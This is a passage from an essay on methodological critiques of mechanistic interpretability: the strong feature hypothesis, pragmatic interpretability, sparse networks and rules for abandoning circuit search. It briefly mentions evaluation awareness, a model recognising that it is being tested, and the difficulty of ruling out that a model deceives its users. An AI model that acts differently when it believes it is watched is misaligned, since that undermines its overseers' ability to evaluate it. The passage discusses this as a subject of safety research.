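Representation engineering also keeps more of the old strategy than the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggest. Its practitioners commonly look for a direction that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken it. They no longer look for circuits or try to list every part, but they still separate one concept from the rest of the model's activity. Their method would fail too if honesty had no representation that they could change without changing everything else.

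### Knowledge that is not stored as a feature

A more specific criticism came from Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he questioned an assumption that he thought many colleagues relied on without stating it. This assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, is that everything a network does consists of operations on directions, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

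Smith's first example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. Its job is simple, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who labels features by reading the text that activates them could find such a counter and still not know what it does. The example is evidence against this usual way of labelling features, but the counter is still a good part of the program.

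Smith takes his second argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program chooses its next move by consulting an internal picture of the board. It must then choose a move on that internal board, which is much the same problem. If it consults a second picture to do that, the problem returns. At some point, the program must produce the right move without looking anything up. Dennett calls knowledge of this kind *tacit*. A network may move knights correctly because many circuits and rules of thumb together produce legal moves, even though none of its features represents the rule for knights.

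This is a good argument against the idea that a catalogue of features could explain everything, but tacit knowledge can have parts. An electronic adding circuit doesn't state the rule for carrying a digit, but engineers can still point to the gates that carry it. Smith suggests that circuits may come first and that features are sometimes only a residue of what circuits do. His argument therefore favours dividing a network into operations rather than representations, as does Sharkey's proposal. It would threaten decomposition as a whole only if the many circuits behind a knight's move had no describable jobs of their own.

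In the discussion below his post, Smith said that a mechanism that clearly does something useful but is hard to express in terms of directions would count against the strong hypothesis. He added that a defender could always rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he called a common move. He also thought the hypothesis implied that a wide enough SAE should settle on a fixed set of true features, perhaps with a visible jump in its scores. As far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

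Smith later thought he should have been more confident and used "is wrong" in the title. He also observed that the view had become much less common, and that people had come to value SAEs as tools for exploration. If he is right, researchers did give up an assumption after it failed. But few of them had ever stated it, so it is hard to say when they gave it up or which result led them to.

### Theories that are wrong and useful

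A false theory can also be useful. Tom Henighan argued this about superposition in the same 2024 update from Anthropic, comparing it to caloric theory, which held that heat is a weightless substance whose particles repel one another, so that it flows out of hot objects into cold ones. Caloric theory was wrong, but it explained most of the measurements available at the time. Sadi Carnot relied on it in 1824 when he worked out the ideal cycle of a heat engine, which is still part of physics. Henighan thinks experiments may well disprove superposition, but hopes it will be correct enough to produce results that outlast it.

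Carnot's work survived because its main conclusion does not refer to caloric. He concluded that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works, and engineers can check that whatever they believe heat to be. Some interpretability results are also independent of the theory that led to them. If researchers move a model's representation from Monday's place on a circle to Thursday's and the answer changes accordingly, that result remains true even if the superposition hypothesis is rejected. The claim that a model contains 12 million features would not survive, because it has no meaning outside the theory and a particular SAE.

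Caloric theory was also open to refutation while people were using it. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt drill produced heat for as long as the drilling continued, which is hard to explain if the metal contains a limited stock of caloric. The theory lasted for decades more, and Carnot did his work during that time. So it can be reasonable to keep working with a theory that faces serious counterevidence. But historians remember caloric because it led to useful results. Le Verrier's search for Vulcan also relied on a theory that had served astronomers well, and it found nothing. Henighan's example shows that a false theory can be worth using, but only results can show whether the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability are worth using.

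### Judging methods by results

The pragmatic programme at Google DeepMind makes results the main standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes his team's new approach. The team chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and can be scored today. Researchers should first try simple methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, or training a probe, and design new ones only if those fail.

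In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Anthropic's researchers wanted to influence this in a Claude Sonnet model, and adding a vector to its activations worked better than more complex methods. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

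This programme answers the charge for its methods. If researchers choose a task and a baseline in advance and SAEs do worse than the baseline, SAEs have failed at that task, and researchers can see this without first settling what a feature is. A team that follows Nanda's rules will then use the baseline instead, so the failure has a definite consequence.

When the programme turns to networks, researchers test whether their tools work instead of whether a model is made of separable parts. Neither a successful probe nor an unsuccessful SAE settles the second question. A tool can also work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, as the Eiffel Tower edits did.

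Researchers can legitimately switch to a different question if it is the one that matters to them. A researcher can detect harmful requests without knowing whether the model decomposes, but needs something like a complete account to say that a model will never deceive its users, because no set of proxy tasks covers every situation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent split in the field between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted interventions. The pragmatic camp can decide that full explanation is not worth pursuing, but it cannot use its scores on proxy tasks to show that full explanation is impossible.

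A pragmatist can also protect a favourite method, as a theorist protects a hard core, by trying it on new tasks until it outperforms the alternatives on one of them by chance. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the tasks before seeing the scores and reporting the results for every task.

### Networks built to come apart

Some researchers train networks that decompose, instead of asking whether ordinary networks do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a simple task did not require. The remaining circuits often had neurons with recognisable meanings and few enough connections for people to follow.

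Fewer connections help because they leave fewer paths to trace. A neuron has a billion paths leading into it from three layers back if every neuron reads from 1,000 others, and 125 if every neuron reads from five. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

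Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, want to build the restriction into the hardware. They start from a simple kind of statistical model,

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

in which each input makes a separate contribution that anyone can plot. Such a model cannot represent interactions between inputs, and adding them soon makes it unreadable. With 20 inputs, there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations of any size. Seet and colleagues propose computers whose units exchange little information but can each do more on their own. Designers would then have to keep interactions local, and the training process would pay a cost for every complicated one.

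Their case rests on an analogy with simpler models and a survey of possible hardware, so it is a proposal that still needs testing. They partly acknowledge the difficulty that brains fit their description, with slow connections and capable neurons, yet are hard to interpret. They attribute this to a mismatch between what neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics. But the same mismatch could occur in their machines, and the complexity would then move from the connections into the units.

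Earlier attempts to design models to be interpretable have had mixed results. Sharkey and colleagues report that many models with restricted activations did not perform competitively, and that superposition often returned. Seet and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and others that gave neurons positions in an imaginary space and penalised long connections. The networks became more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small.

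If a sparse network eventually matched an ordinary one on every benchmark, that would show that the tasks do not require a network that resists decomposition. It would seriously weaken the view that the complexity of language makes such networks inevitable. But it would not show that the ordinary network can be decomposed, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods.

The inference from a sparse network to an ordinary one is even weaker when the sparse network performs worse. The ordinary network's advantage might depend on many small interactions. If the sparse network gets 90 of 100 questions right and the ordinary one gets 97, we learn nothing from the sparse network's circuits about how the ordinary one gets the other seven.

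Researchers could test the connection directly by finding a circuit in the sparse network, using it to predict what a particular intervention will do to the ordinary network, and checking whether that prediction is more accurate than one from a random circuit. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results that suggest their method can help to explain existing dense models. If such predictions regularly came true, sparse networks would be good guides to ordinary ones, but until then they are evidence only about what engineers can build.

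### Deriving the assumptions from training

An ordinary network's structure results from its training, so a theory of training might help predict when decomposition should work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes such a theory, "learning mechanics", which would describe mathematically how networks change as they learn. One of its tasks would be to state precisely, and where necessary challenge, four assumptions of interpretability: that features are directions, that features and circuits have locations, that each feature or circuit matters on few inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler modules.

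In the toy model of superposition, one can calculate, before looking inside the network, how rare the features must be for superposition to lower the loss. A theory of real networks would have to make similar predictions from measurable properties of the data, the architecture and the training process. It might predict, for instance, that training on one kind of data produces localised circuits and training on another does not.

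A theory of when localised circuits must exist and when they cannot would weaken the charge of unfalsifiability more than any new kind of part could. At present, researchers who find no parts of one kind can look for another, because they have no theory that predicts what they should have found. If they had one, failing to find circuits where it predicted them, or finding them where it ruled them out, would count against it.

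No such theory exists yet. The same paper lists a formal definition of features among its open problems and expresses hope for progress on them within a decade. It also predicts that learning mechanics will focus on aggregate statistics and be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. A theory could therefore predict that most circuits in a network are small without showing whether the behaviour a researcher cares about has a small circuit.

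### When to stop

Researchers must therefore decide for themselves when to stop looking, and the decision is less arbitrary if they write down the conditions before they begin. For a single behaviour, they would set the same limits that make a claim about small circuits refutable, and also decide how much effort to spend. Any of the following would then be a good reason to abandon the strategy for that behaviour, though the thresholds are only illustrations.

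The failure of several methods to find a mechanism is evidence against it if they would probably have found it had it existed. Researchers can estimate this probability by planting known mechanisms in similar networks and counting how often each method recovers them. If three methods each find 80% of planted mechanisms and their errors are independent, all three would miss an existing one only 0.8% of the time. If each finds only 30%, all three would miss it 34% of the time, and their failure would be weak evidence. In practice, the errors will not be fully independent, because many methods assume that features are directions. Planted mechanisms may also be tidier than those that training produces. Researchers should therefore use methods that differ in their assumptions and treat 0.8% as optimistic.

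*The explanation grows with the data.* If a researcher needs 40 parts to explain 100 prompts, 80 to explain 200 and 160 to explain 400, she is probably listing cases instead of finding parts that the network reuses. If she needed 40, 46 and 48 parts instead, she would have good reason to continue. Smith notes a similar problem with SAEs, which could in the limit give every data point its own feature.

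*Two changes of unit in a row lead to no successful new prediction.* One such change may be bad luck, but after two, the researcher is probably only redescribing results she already had.

*A simpler method works as well.* This applies when the researcher has a practical aim, such as detecting a certain kind of request. If a probe does as well on new data and takes far fewer resources, she should use it.

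Before researchers abandon the strategy for a whole model, they should try it on behaviours drawn at random from a list that they did not compile with tractability in mind. Suppose they attempt 20 behaviours and succeed with four. If the strategy worked on at least half of the behaviours on the list, a result this poor would occur less than 0.6% of the time, so they could reject that hypothesis for that model and that list. Whether a success rate of about a fifth is worth the effort depends on the resources each attempt takes and on what else they could do with the time.

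A researcher who stops looking for parts under one of these rules has decided to study the network in another way, perhaps through its behaviour or through a few directions that she can use to steer it. She has not shown that the network has no parts. She should also say what would make her resume the search. A reasonable condition is that someone uses a new kind of part to successfully predict a similar behaviour in a model that was not used to develop the method.
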